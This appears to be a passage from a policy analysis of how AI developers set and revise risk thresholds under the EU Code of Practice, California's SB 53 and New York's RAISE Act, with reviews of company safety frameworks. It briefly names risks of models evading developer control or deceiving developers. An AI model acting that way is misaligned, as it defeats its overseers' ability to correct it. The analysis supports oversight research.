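Strictly speaking, the criteria may not have come before all the test results. By 13 October the pre-training run is five weeks old, and Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at suitable points throughout a model's life. The European Commission treats everything from the start of that run as the same model, so a score from an unfinished version in early October is already a result from this one. But that score would give only a rough idea of the final one, so the gap matters less than it might seem.

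A late notification is a bigger problem. Another developer might estimate that its model will stay just below the threshold, then discover on 2 February, as its main tests begin, that extra training will take it over. It has until 16 February to notify the Commission. Four weeks after that is 16 March, the day of release, so the deadline two weeks before release comes first. The developer could finish its tests on Friday 27 February and confirm its first framework on Monday 2 March, after seeing every result.

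The release deadline is a weak protection. Appendix 3 suggests allowing at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. A developer could therefore meet a deadline two weeks before release with its tests half finished, even if it released the model as soon as testing ended.

Most large signatories will already have written risk tiers when they train their next model, because one framework covers all of a company's models. For them, the important question is whether they can change those tiers.

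### Moving a tier after the test

Under Measure 1.3, developers must update their frameworks "as appropriate". Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Developers must also reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident. They do not have to keep their frameworks unchanged between a test and a release.

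The developer in the table can therefore see its 63% on 27 February, approve a cut-off of 75% on 2 March, send the new version to the AI Office by 9 March and release the model on 16 March. It does not need the AI Office's approval. The deadline two weeks before release may not apply to updates, since Measure 1.1 mentions only confirming "the Framework". If it does not, the developer could approve the change on Friday 13 March, and the AI Office might not receive it until 20 March, four days after the release.

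The developer would still have to justify why a model scoring up to 75% poses an acceptable risk, and state in the changelog why it changed the cut-off. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A change made to get one model released would not meet that definition, but one made because undergraduates also score 60% might, and the developer can give that reason whatever its real motive. The AI Office could compare the date of the change with the date of the test, but it might have to request the dates, because Measure 7.3, which lists the test details that go into a Model Report, does not expressly require them.

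The Code has no rule that allows stricter tiers at any time but delays looser ones until the next model. Such a rule would be better than freezing every framework during testing, which would prevent a developer from tightening its criteria after an alarming result.

Under the Code, a developer must change its tiers after a test if the model has reached the highest one, because Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. If the highest is tier 2, set at 60%, a model that scores 63% has reached it. The developer could keep tier 2 at 60% and add a tier 3 at 80%, setting a new limit and leaving the old one in force. But it could also meet this requirement by moving tier 2 to 75%.

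### Are the tiers "defined preemptively"?

Some early readers took the Code to require developers to set their risk acceptance criteria in advance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code's risk tiers are "defined preemptively" and that this ensures developers cannot flexibly adjust their risk tolerance before a deployment decision. CSET considered this critical because commercial interests could otherwise interfere with caution. Soder and Prović likewise described the Code as requiring companies to pre-define their risk thresholds.

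The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on another commitment, shows how to interpret such a text. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions and related law, the purpose of the rule, and *effet utile*, the principle in EU law that a rule should have practical effect. The same methods produce a respectable argument for CSET's reading. A developer has to describe how it "will determine" whether risks are acceptable, which suggests that the determination comes later. The duties to forecast when models will reach new tiers, and to plan safeguards for them, would make little sense if companies could invent the tiers afterwards. The best point is that developers who sign the chapter agree to interpret it in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a criterion fitted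 to a result does neither.

However, the chapter never requires developers to set criteria before testing. The drafters dropped the word "pre-defined", but this is weak evidence by itself, since they may have thought the word unnecessary once the criteria had to be in the framework. Stronger evidence is that they set exact deadlines elsewhere, such as five business days for sending the AI Office an update, but linked none of the framework's deadlines to a test. Developers also define criteria for each risk they identify, and they identify risks partly from information about the model in question. If a developer discovers a new kind of risk halfway through an assessment, it can't have had a criterion for that risk at the start. The drafters also wanted risk management to keep up with new capabilities through regular updates, which is hard to reconcile with fixed tiers.

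CSET is right that the tiers must be in a written framework, and the deadlines usually mean that the framework comes before the main tests. It goes too far in concluding that developers cannot adjust their tolerance before deployment. They can if they record the change in a dated document, give a reason and send it to the AI Office. The AI Office might still rely on the argument from purpose to reject a change explained only by the test result. That would be a sensible interpretation, but the Code does not state it.

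### Models much like an earlier one

Many new models differ little from those already on sale, and Appendix 2 reduces some of the duties for them. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk by comparing it with a safe reference model. The new model must not introduce any materially different way for harm to occur, and it must have no known difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

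The developer of such a model does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report or have independent evaluators test the model before release. If the model is similarly safe for every risk, the developer can also skip the routine six-monthly updates of the report. The developer still has to define criteria and find the risks acceptable, but may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. A model that scores 63% is therefore still in tier 2, however closely it resembles its predecessor.

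The choice of reference model is more of a concern. It may be any model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, even if its developer never compared it with an acceptance criterion, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If an older model scored 62% in early 2025, the developer could argue that a new one scoring 63% is similarly safe and needs no outside testing. The new model can then serve as a reference itself, once it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report. Several small increases could add up to a large one, much like the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. Appendix 2 does require a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors, and a reference model loses its status if it no longer meets the conditions. The developer then has six months to find another or complete the steps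 it skipped.

### What the public can see

The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, and a Model Report with redactions only where national security law requires them. For the public, a developer publishes summaries of both under Measure 10.2, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer whose models are all similarly safe or safer doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework.

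The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the results and the safeguards. Measure 10.2 sets no minimum content for the summary of a framework, so a developer could reasonably claim that it may omit its cut-off scores, and perhaps some of its tiers. CSET criticised these limits for reducing public scrutiny. Developers have good reasons to keep the details of a filter secret, since they could help someone defeat it. These reasons apply much less to the tiers, because knowing that a developer puts a model in tier 2 at 60% on a virology test does not help anybody make a pathogen.

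A gap in a public document is therefore weak evidence that a developer has broken its promises. If a published framework has no tiers for manipulation, the AI Office may hold a longer version that includes them. The evidence is much stronger if the company says the published document is its complete framework or explains that it has chosen not to set such tiers.

The limits also affect what outsiders can learn about when a developer changed its criteria. Measure 10.2 covers updates only in summary and does not expressly require the developer to publish the changelog. A developer that raised its cut-off from 60% to 75% could put the dated explanation only in the version it sends to the AI Office.

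## The California and New York statutes, September 2025 to March 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed a rewrite that copies most of SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In their current form, both laws require less than the EU Code on risk acceptance criteria. A large developer must have at least one capability threshold and probably has to state it in its framework. The developer does not have to make the threshold measurable or set it before testing, and may release a model that reaches it.

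### Who and what the laws cover

Both laws apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in that total. Only a "large frontier developer" has to publish a framework, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its release date and intended uses, but doesn't have to publish a framework or risk assessment. New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

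Business groups criticized the revenue test much as Newsom had criticized the scope of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued in a letter that a small company could build an equally risky model, and gave China's DeepSeek as an example. The letter is reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill dated 11 September. Senator Wiener told the committee that day that he did not want to put the same obligations on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

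Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight.

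This list is narrower than the EU Code's four specified risks. It omits manipulation, and it probably excludes a model that only helps human hackers, because people direct the attack. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 did cover a model that could "assist in a cyberattack".

### Two readings of the clause on thresholds

The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a section of the state's Business and Professions Code, requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten items. Item 2, the provision on criteria, is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models capable enough to create a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* repeats the item word for word, but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how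 the developer "handles" it.

On a strict reading, a developer must have thresholds and state them in its framework, while on a loose reading it need only describe how it sets them. A developer relying on the loose reading might state no thresholds and write only that a panel of biologists advises it each year on where to set them, and that its safety team tests every model against them.

The grammar favours the loose reading, because a framework can describe how the developer approaches "defining" thresholds without stating the thresholds themselves. But the words "used by" are hard to reconcile with having no thresholds, since a developer that uses none cannot describe how it defines the ones it uses. The words could mean "any thresholds that the developer happens to use". However, item 6 in the same list, on updating the framework, refers to "any criteria that trigger updates", which shows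 that the drafters marked those criteria as optional but did not do the same for thresholds.

The phrase "which may include" describes the thresholds, so it makes only having several tiers optional. One developer may have a single threshold for biological weapons and another may have four, but it does not follow that a developer may have none.

The duty to "comply with" the framework fits both readings. A developer can comply with a method by convening its panel of biologists, or with a stated threshold by acting on it. But the duty makes more sense on the strict reading, because outsiders can hardly tell whether a company obeyed a threshold it never disclosed. The statutory definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" also favors the strict reading, since a protocol for assessing models is of little use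 if it omits the point at which a model counts as dangerous.

The committee's September analysis contains evidence for both readings. It lists "the capability thresholds the developer will use" as a required part of a framework, which supports the strict reading. But its opening summary describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and "whether" suggests that a company could answer that it does not. The summary is weaker evidence because the committee had written almost the same sentence in July about an earlier version of the bill.

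The statutes are better read as requiring a developer to set at least one threshold and state it, though a description in words is enough. A California court could still accept a framework that describes only the developer's method and states no threshold. That would be harder to defend in New York, because a framework that omits the thresholds hardly describes "in detail" how the developer handles them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, calls the two states' framework duties identical. The lists of subjects are identical, but New York adds the words "in detail", and courts normally presume that extra words in a statute have some effect.

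### What the clause leaves out

Even on the strict reading, a developer could define its threshold as "meaningful help to a novice making a known biological weapon" without naming a test or score. Unlike the EU Code, neither statute requires tiers to be measurable.

Neither law sets a date by which a developer must choose its thresholds. A large developer must publish a transparency report, the statutes' name for the model report, before or when it releases a model. The closest thing to a deadline is the requirement that this report summarise the risk assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's framework, which means some version of the framework must exist before those assessments. The developer may still change its thresholds during or after testing.

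The thresholds only identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither statute requires a developer to state how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion define how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but they do not limit how likely a developer may allow that harm to become.

The list also does not bar release. Item 3 covers applying safeguards, and item 4 covers reviewing them "as part of the decision to deploy". A developer could satisfy item 4 by writing that its chief executive decides whether to deploy after reading the test results and the safety team's advice. If the chief executive released a tier 2 model against that advice, the developer would still have followed its framework.

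### Bound by its own words

Both laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, even where these go beyond the legal minimum, and each state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if they do not. A company's promise not to release a tier 2 model without tested filters therefore becomes a legal duty, which it was not under the Seoul commitments. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the September hearing that the bill would be the first legislation to hold companies to such promises.

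What this duty requires depends on what the company wrote in its framework. Suppose two developers each release, without filters, a model that scores 63% on the virology test. The first developer's framework puts any model scoring at least 60% in tier 2 and requires filters before release. The second developer's framework promises to weigh a range of evidence on whether a model gives novices meaningful help, and to apply the safeguards the developer considers appropriate. The first developer has broken the law, while the second has probably complied, even though it did the same thing with an equally capable model. A company lawyer would therefore advise against publishing numerical thresholds.

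Anthropic expected the law to have a better effect on what companies promise. Its letter supporting SB 53, reprinted in the committee's September analysis, said that without the law developers could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The law makes such a retreat more visible, because a company that weakens its framework has to publish the new version and give reasons. But the law doesn't forbid the retreat, and companies that make exact promises risk penalties they could largely avoid by making vague ones.

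The EU Code gives its signatories a reason to be exact, but they can send the figures only to the AI Office, so they still have an incentive to keep their public frameworks vague.

### Moving the cut-off from 60% to 75%

The model in the dated EU example used too little computation to fall under California's law, so this example uses a larger model with the same dates. Its developer finishes testing on 27 February 2026 with a score of 63%, approves raising the tier 2 cut-off from 60% to 75% on 2 March, and releases the model on 16 March. The developer's published framework includes the 60% cut-off.

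California's law permits the change. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so this developer has until 1 April, sixteen days after the release. The statute does not define "material", but a change that takes a model out of a tier surely qualifies.

The justification needs no particular content. The developer could write that undergraduates also score 60%, and leave out that it made the change three days after finishing its tests. It does not have to date the change, show the old number beside the new one or keep the earlier version online. As under the EU Code, a developer that keeps its cut-off in an internal test plan could claim that its framework had not changed, and publish nothing.

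It is less clear which cut-off the developer had to comply with on 16 March. If it had to follow the framework on its website, the cut-off was still 60%, and releasing the model without tier 2 safeguards was a violation. If a change takes effect once the developer adopts it, the cut-off was 75%. The 30-day rule favours 75%, because it implies that a developer can change its framework before publishing the change. A cautious developer would avoid the dispute by publishing the change before releasing the model.

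The ban on misleading statements offers more protection. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, and a large one also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. If a developer set its cut-off after testing, it would be false for its transparency report to describe the model as having stayed below a cut-off set beforehand. A report that gives only "cut-off 75%, score 63%" would be accurate, but readers would naturally assume that the cut-off came first, so the Attorney General could argue that it misleads them.

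The developer might then rely on an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A team that misjudged how well its tests had drawn out the model's abilities might qualify, as might a company whose sincere estimate of low risk turned out to be wrong. A company that knows it moved the cut-off after seeing the result would find it much harder to qualify. The ban covers only statements, so a developer that reports neither the cut-off nor the date of the change has said nothing false about them. Leaving them out breaks the law only if it makes something else in the report misleading.

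Developers may also redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. If a developer redacted its cut-off, readers would at least know that something was missing, which they might not learn from a public summary under the EU Code. The developer doesn't have to give this notice if its framework never included a number.

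### What SB 53 lost between July and September 2025

An earlier draft would have made it much clearer that developers had to describe their thresholds, not only a method. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 16 July sets out amendments to which Wiener had agreed. These required a developer to publish a protocol describing "in specific detail" its thresholds, how it would assess whether a model had reached them, and what it would do in response to each.

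The committee argued that such thresholds were already common. It quoted Google's statement that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It also argued that publishing thresholds would make developers more accountable, because outside experts could test a model against the same thresholds and check the developer's report.

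The July text would also have made it much harder for the developer with the 63% score to move its cut-off quietly. A model reaching a threshold for the first time counted as a "critical safety incident", which the developer had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days of discovering it. A developer that saw the score on 27 February would have had to report by 14 March, and raising the cut-off on 2 March could hardly have undone the discovery. The developer would also have had to state in its transparency report whether the model had reached a threshold, what it had done about it and why it had decided to release the model.

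From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to report whether they had substantially complied with their protocols. The auditor would also have listed any passages too unclear to assess for compliance, probably including any promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, and sent the Attorney General a summary.

Legislators last amended the bill on 5 September, according to the bill history in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025). By then they had removed the audits, the duty to report a crossed threshold and the words "in specific detail". They had also replaced the three duties to state thresholds, explain how to assess them and set out a response with a single clause on "defining and assessing" thresholds. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. The business groups still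 opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, but said they appreciated the change in the level of detail. Wiener told the hearing that the disclosures "have been streamlined and simplified".

In the final text, legislators added the words "comply with" to the July version, which strengthened the duty to follow a framework. But they also removed the check on whether anyone could tell if a developer had followed it.

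This history is the best support for the loose reading of the clause, because courts often infer that a legislature meant to drop a requirement it deleted. But after the deletion, when the committee had the final wording, it wrote that frameworks must include the thresholds.

### The RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025

New York initially took a different approach. The State Senate passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025), and it became law on 19 December (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). The text contained no clause on thresholds, but it forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

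Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a serious crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The ban went beyond public release because "deploy" included a developer's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

The state had set its own limit on acceptable risk, though a very general one that a court would have had to apply case by case. A developer could not have relaxed this limit by rewriting its documents. If a court found that the model with the 63% score created an unreasonable risk of a biological attack when released without filters, the developer could not have defended itself by pointing to its new 75% cut-off.

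The bill's testing requirements were more exact than its limit on risk. A developer's protocol had to describe "in detail" how it would evaluate whether a model posed an unreasonable risk, and whether misuse, modification or combination with other software could increase that risk. The developer also had to record its tests and results, when reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. But it did not have to specify which result would make the risk unreasonable. SB 1047 did not require this either, though it required the protocol before training. The RAISE Act required the protocol only before deployment, so a developer could have written it after seeing its test results.

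As under SB 1047, a developer would at least have left dated records of any revisions to its protocol. The Attorney General could request the protocol, redacted only where federal law required it.

The bill introduced in the New York State Assembly in March 2025 required a protocol specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, along with annual independent audits. Both requirements had been removed by June. The text that passed contains no audit duty, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm's summary, attributes one to the law that Hochul signed, and the California committee's July analysis attributed one to the bill that New York's legislature had passed.

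### The replacement of March 2026

The ban on unreasonable risk was already unlikely to last when Hochul signed it. According to Cooley, she did so on condition that legislators amend the law in 2026, and she signed the amended version on 27 March. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) repeals the December text and replaces it with California's system, including the clause on thresholds, the duty to comply with one's own framework and the 30-day rule.

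The new law drops the ban on unreasonable risk and the duty to keep dated records of revisions. Its rule against misleading statements no longer mentions omissions, but it now covers careless statements as well as knowing ones. The new law also covers fewer models. The December version included a smaller model that a developer had trained with the help of a frontier model, if the computation cost more than $5 million. Such a model is now covered only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations.

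New York therefore replaced a limit on acceptable risk with a duty to disclose thresholds. It could have had both, and they would have worked well together. A court deciding whether a release was unreasonably risky could have started from the developer's own stated threshold and asked why the developer had moved it.

The December law was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. The replacement postponed that date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March. A ban on releasing unreasonably risky models may therefore have technically been in force in New York for about a week.

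No company has yet had to publish a framework or transparency report under New York's law. The documents that developers published in 2025 and 2026 are therefore evidence of how they responded to California's statute and the EU Code, not to New York's law.

### Is disclosure enough?

In a November 2025 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued against relying on disclosure and opposed SB 53 as a model for federal law. It called the statute "a good first step for transparency" but quoted Newsom's own remark that it "does a little, not enough". ARI objected that SB 53 does not require a company's commitments to be adequate. It argued that a company could in effect say that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, and could drop any commitment by publishing an updated policy. A company that found a substantial catastrophic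 risk in a model already in use would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. ARI also said that nobody systematically checks compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

ARI somewhat overstates the point about doing nothing. A company that did nothing would have no thresholds in use and no protocols for reducing risk, so its document would probably not count as a framework. But a company could come close by setting its only biological threshold at a model that designs and releases a pathogen without human help, and promising no safeguards for anything less. ARI correctly describes the freedom to drop commitments and the lack of a duty to reduce known risks, except that a company must also publish a reason for the change. ARI preferred the RAISE Act as passed, which included a ban on unreasonable risk that New York repealed four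 months later.

In its findings, California's legislature stated an intent "to create more transparency" but conceded that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's findings include nearly the same sentence about due care. Neither legislature claimed that disclosure would be sufficient. The California committee described the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", a phrase from the *International AI Safety Report*: rules based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Mandatory reporting would give the state information in the meantime. Wiener also argued at the hearing that the large companies had already committed to safety measures, and that if nobody acted and something went badly wrong, the reaction could damage innovation far more than his bill would.

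This is a good answer to those who wanted the state to set a limit in 2025, when nobody could have defended a particular number. It does not justify removing the July provisions, which left the choice of thresholds to developers. Those provisions required developers to state their thresholds, report when a model first reached one, and write clearly enough for an auditor to check what they had done. A legislature that later wanted to set a limit would need this information. Under the final text, a developer can comply with SB 53 for years without disclosing any cut-off score or when it chose one.

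## Frameworks published by Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, 2025 to 2026

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks since the Seoul summit. Nine of these contain capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Abu Dhabi-based G42. Mistral AI signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists it among six companies that had not published the framework they promised at Seoul.

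Most large developers therefore have some kind of written criterion, but few have one that an outsider could measure. Most also keep a good deal of discretion over what they do when a model meets their criterion.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company had already had a voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. Anthropic said the new document would serve as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the older one would continue to describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

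Under its compliance framework, Anthropic assesses models in tiers. The framework at first covered cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. By July 2026 Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, so it now covers all four risks for which the EU Code requires tiers.

The voluntary policy covers less, with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Its May 2025 version described models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but left both the exact threshold and the safeguards undecided. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic dropped the category in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anyone who read only the voluntary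 policy would conclude that Anthropic has no criterion for cyberattacks.

The separation also determines which promises California can enforce. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could seek a penalty if Anthropic broke a promise in its compliance framework, but probably not if the promise appeared only in its voluntary policy. The Attorney General could argue that the policy also describes how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk and is therefore part of the framework in substance, but Anthropic has made that argument harder by stating publicly which document is its compliance framework. The ban on misleading statements still applies to both documents, so Anthropic could not lawfully claim to have followed a voluntary threshold that it had ignored.

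Anthropic's February revision (version 3.0), for example, removed its commitments to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Those commitments had already allowed it to relax the safeguards if a competitor did without them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks promise by promise, and classed 56 of the 86 material changes in this revision as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks, but it requires developers to publish and justify changes only to the framework that the law itself requires, and Anthropic had placed its pause commitments outside that framework. Anthropic explained their removal at length, though SB 53 did not require it to.

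Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from the voluntary policy to a compliance document, which should make them easier to enforce. In describing the revision, Anthropic did not connect the removal from one document with the addition to the other, as Zhu notes, so few readers would have noticed the move.

Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the framework SB 53 requires. The law's penalties give a company reason to promise little in the required framework, while it can set more ambitious criteria in the voluntary policy. But it can also abandon those criteria more easily.

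Anthropic has revised both documents often. By 8 July, the voluntary policy was at version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). The compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosts them. Anthropic keeps an itemised changelog, which SB 53 does not require, but Zhu points out that nobody can check it against the withdrawn versions. If Anthropic had changed a tier after testing a model, outsiders would have only its own description of the original tier.

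### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta refused to sign the EU Code, so SB 53 is the only one of the three instruments that currently binds it to a framework. The second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026), starts from disasters the company wants to prevent rather than from model abilities. For each disaster, the framework describes threat scenarios, or ways it could happen.

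In one biological scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill learn enough to "succeed at complex chemical or biological workflows". In one cyber scenario, a model automates the "discovery and exploitation of cyber vulnerabilities" in popular software. The flaws must be ones that would take expert teams a month or more to find on average, and the model must make the work much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI.

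Meta sorts models into three tiers before taking any safeguards into account. A model is "high" if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios, and "moderate or lower" if it could not. A model is "critical" if continued development might itself contribute substantially to a scenario, or if release might "uniquely enable" one in a way that Meta can't prevent under its release plans.

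Meta calls none of these tiers unacceptable, but it sets firm conditions for the top two. It may release a high or critical model only after it has defined, put in place and validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. It must meet the same condition before developing a critical model further. Meta thus specifies what follows from a risk rating more fully than either American statute requires.

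Meta's criterion is much looser. The month of expert work is a usable measure, but Meta does not define what counts as a substantial contribution or set a test and cut-off score for it. Meta says it does "not have a fixed set of evaluations" because the science of evaluating models is young and tests change as models improve. Staff choose the tests based on what a particular model can do and the latest research.

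That is a fair reason to replace an old test, but it also lets a developer change the standard after seeing the result, which a criterion set in advance is supposed to prevent. With a framework like Meta's, the hypothetical developer with the 63% score would not need to raise its cut-off from 60% to 75%. It could decide that the virology test was out of date, run a harder one, and conclude that the model did not contribute substantially to any scenario, without changing the framework. At Meta, the same two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the tier and decide on release.

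Meta does better on the problem of risk creep, at least for cyberattacks. Its three cyber scenarios compare a model's help with what would be feasible without frontier AI, so a rival's release does not raise the baseline. Its chemical and biological scenarios include no such baseline. Google's September 2025 framework, by contrast, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's May 2025 policy stated that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. Meta's critical tier has some of the same weakness, since a model can hardly "uniquely enable" an attack once several others can do so.

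### Google's undefined amount of harm

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, two months after the EU Code, and version 3.1 in 2026. Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". In version 3.0, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", as quoted by Anterola and colleagues.

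This wording comes closer than most to a limit on risk itself because it refers to expected harm. But Google does not give an amount, so two experts with identical test results could disagree about whether a model had reached the level, and the threshold includes no test that might settle the matter. Google's general description of the levels, which associates them with a "heightened risk of severe harm", is no more exact. Stelling and colleagues object that it defines neither the risk nor the harm.

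Google's capability level for models that speed up AI research became less specific between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 set the level at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 dropped the figure and the dates and compared progress with "historical rates" instead, even though Google announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The figure was only an example, so removing it loosened Google's commitment only a little. But Google has signed the Code, which calls for measurable tiers, so the change was a step in the wrong direction.

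Google also stated that its levels for misaligned models were exploratory, and that it did not "associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". The Code requires signatories to set such criteria for loss of control. The public version of Google's framework sets none for a model that might resist or deceive its developer, but Google may meet the duty through its separate thresholds for automated AI research, or through a longer version of the framework that only the AI Office receives.

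Version 3.0 of Google's framework mostly leaves the decision about how to respond to judgement. If a model reaches a level for misuse, the framework lists safeguards that Google's response "may include". It also refers to an "appropriate governance function" instead of naming three internal councils, as the previous version did. Version 3.1 partly reversed the trend, strengthening ten commitments and weakening six by Zhu's count.

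### xAI's disappearing thresholds

xAI has published five versions of its framework, including a draft: two in February 2025, then one each in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. METR singled out xAI and the coding company Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most developers. That ought to make xAI's criteria among the easiest to check.

xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyberattack tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. Discouragingly, the final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

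This is the nearest real counterpart to the developer with the 63% score, but the thresholds were in a draft, so xAI had not yet committed to them. xAI also didn't explain why it removed them, and the order of events doesn't show the reason. Even so, if a company drops a criterion a month after its model exceeds it, the criterion has not constrained the company.

xAI's 2025 framework used a figure for harm instead of capability thresholds. It covered misuse that causes "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Like the figures in SB 53, this one defines how large a disaster must be to count, but not what probability of such a disaster is acceptable. The planned response was also weak, as xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and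 unjustifiable".

The June 2026 version contains 44 material changes, and Zhu classes 24 of them as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment. As with its earlier revisions, xAI published no account of the changes, so readers have to compare the two texts line by line to find out whether a particular numerical limit was kept.

If xAI counts as a large developer under SB 53 and uses this document to comply, the missing explanation probably means it did not meet the duty to justify material changes within 30 days. The EU Code also requires a changelog, but xAI could have sent that to the AI Office privately.

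### Microsoft, Amazon and the overall comparison

Microsoft revised its 2025 framework in 2026. Both Microsoft and Amazon set capability thresholds and promise to retest models with safeguards in place, a useful step that several competitors omit. Amazon also describes its protections against theft in unusual detail, including the encryption standards. Stelling and colleagues found that both companies listed safeguards against misuse, such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring outputs, without specifying which would apply at each capability level.

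The table compares the documents. The last column uses Zhu's counts of material changes. A change counts as identified only if a reader could learn from the developer's own account what changed and in which direction.

| Document | Criterion | What follows when a model meets it | Can outsiders follow changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
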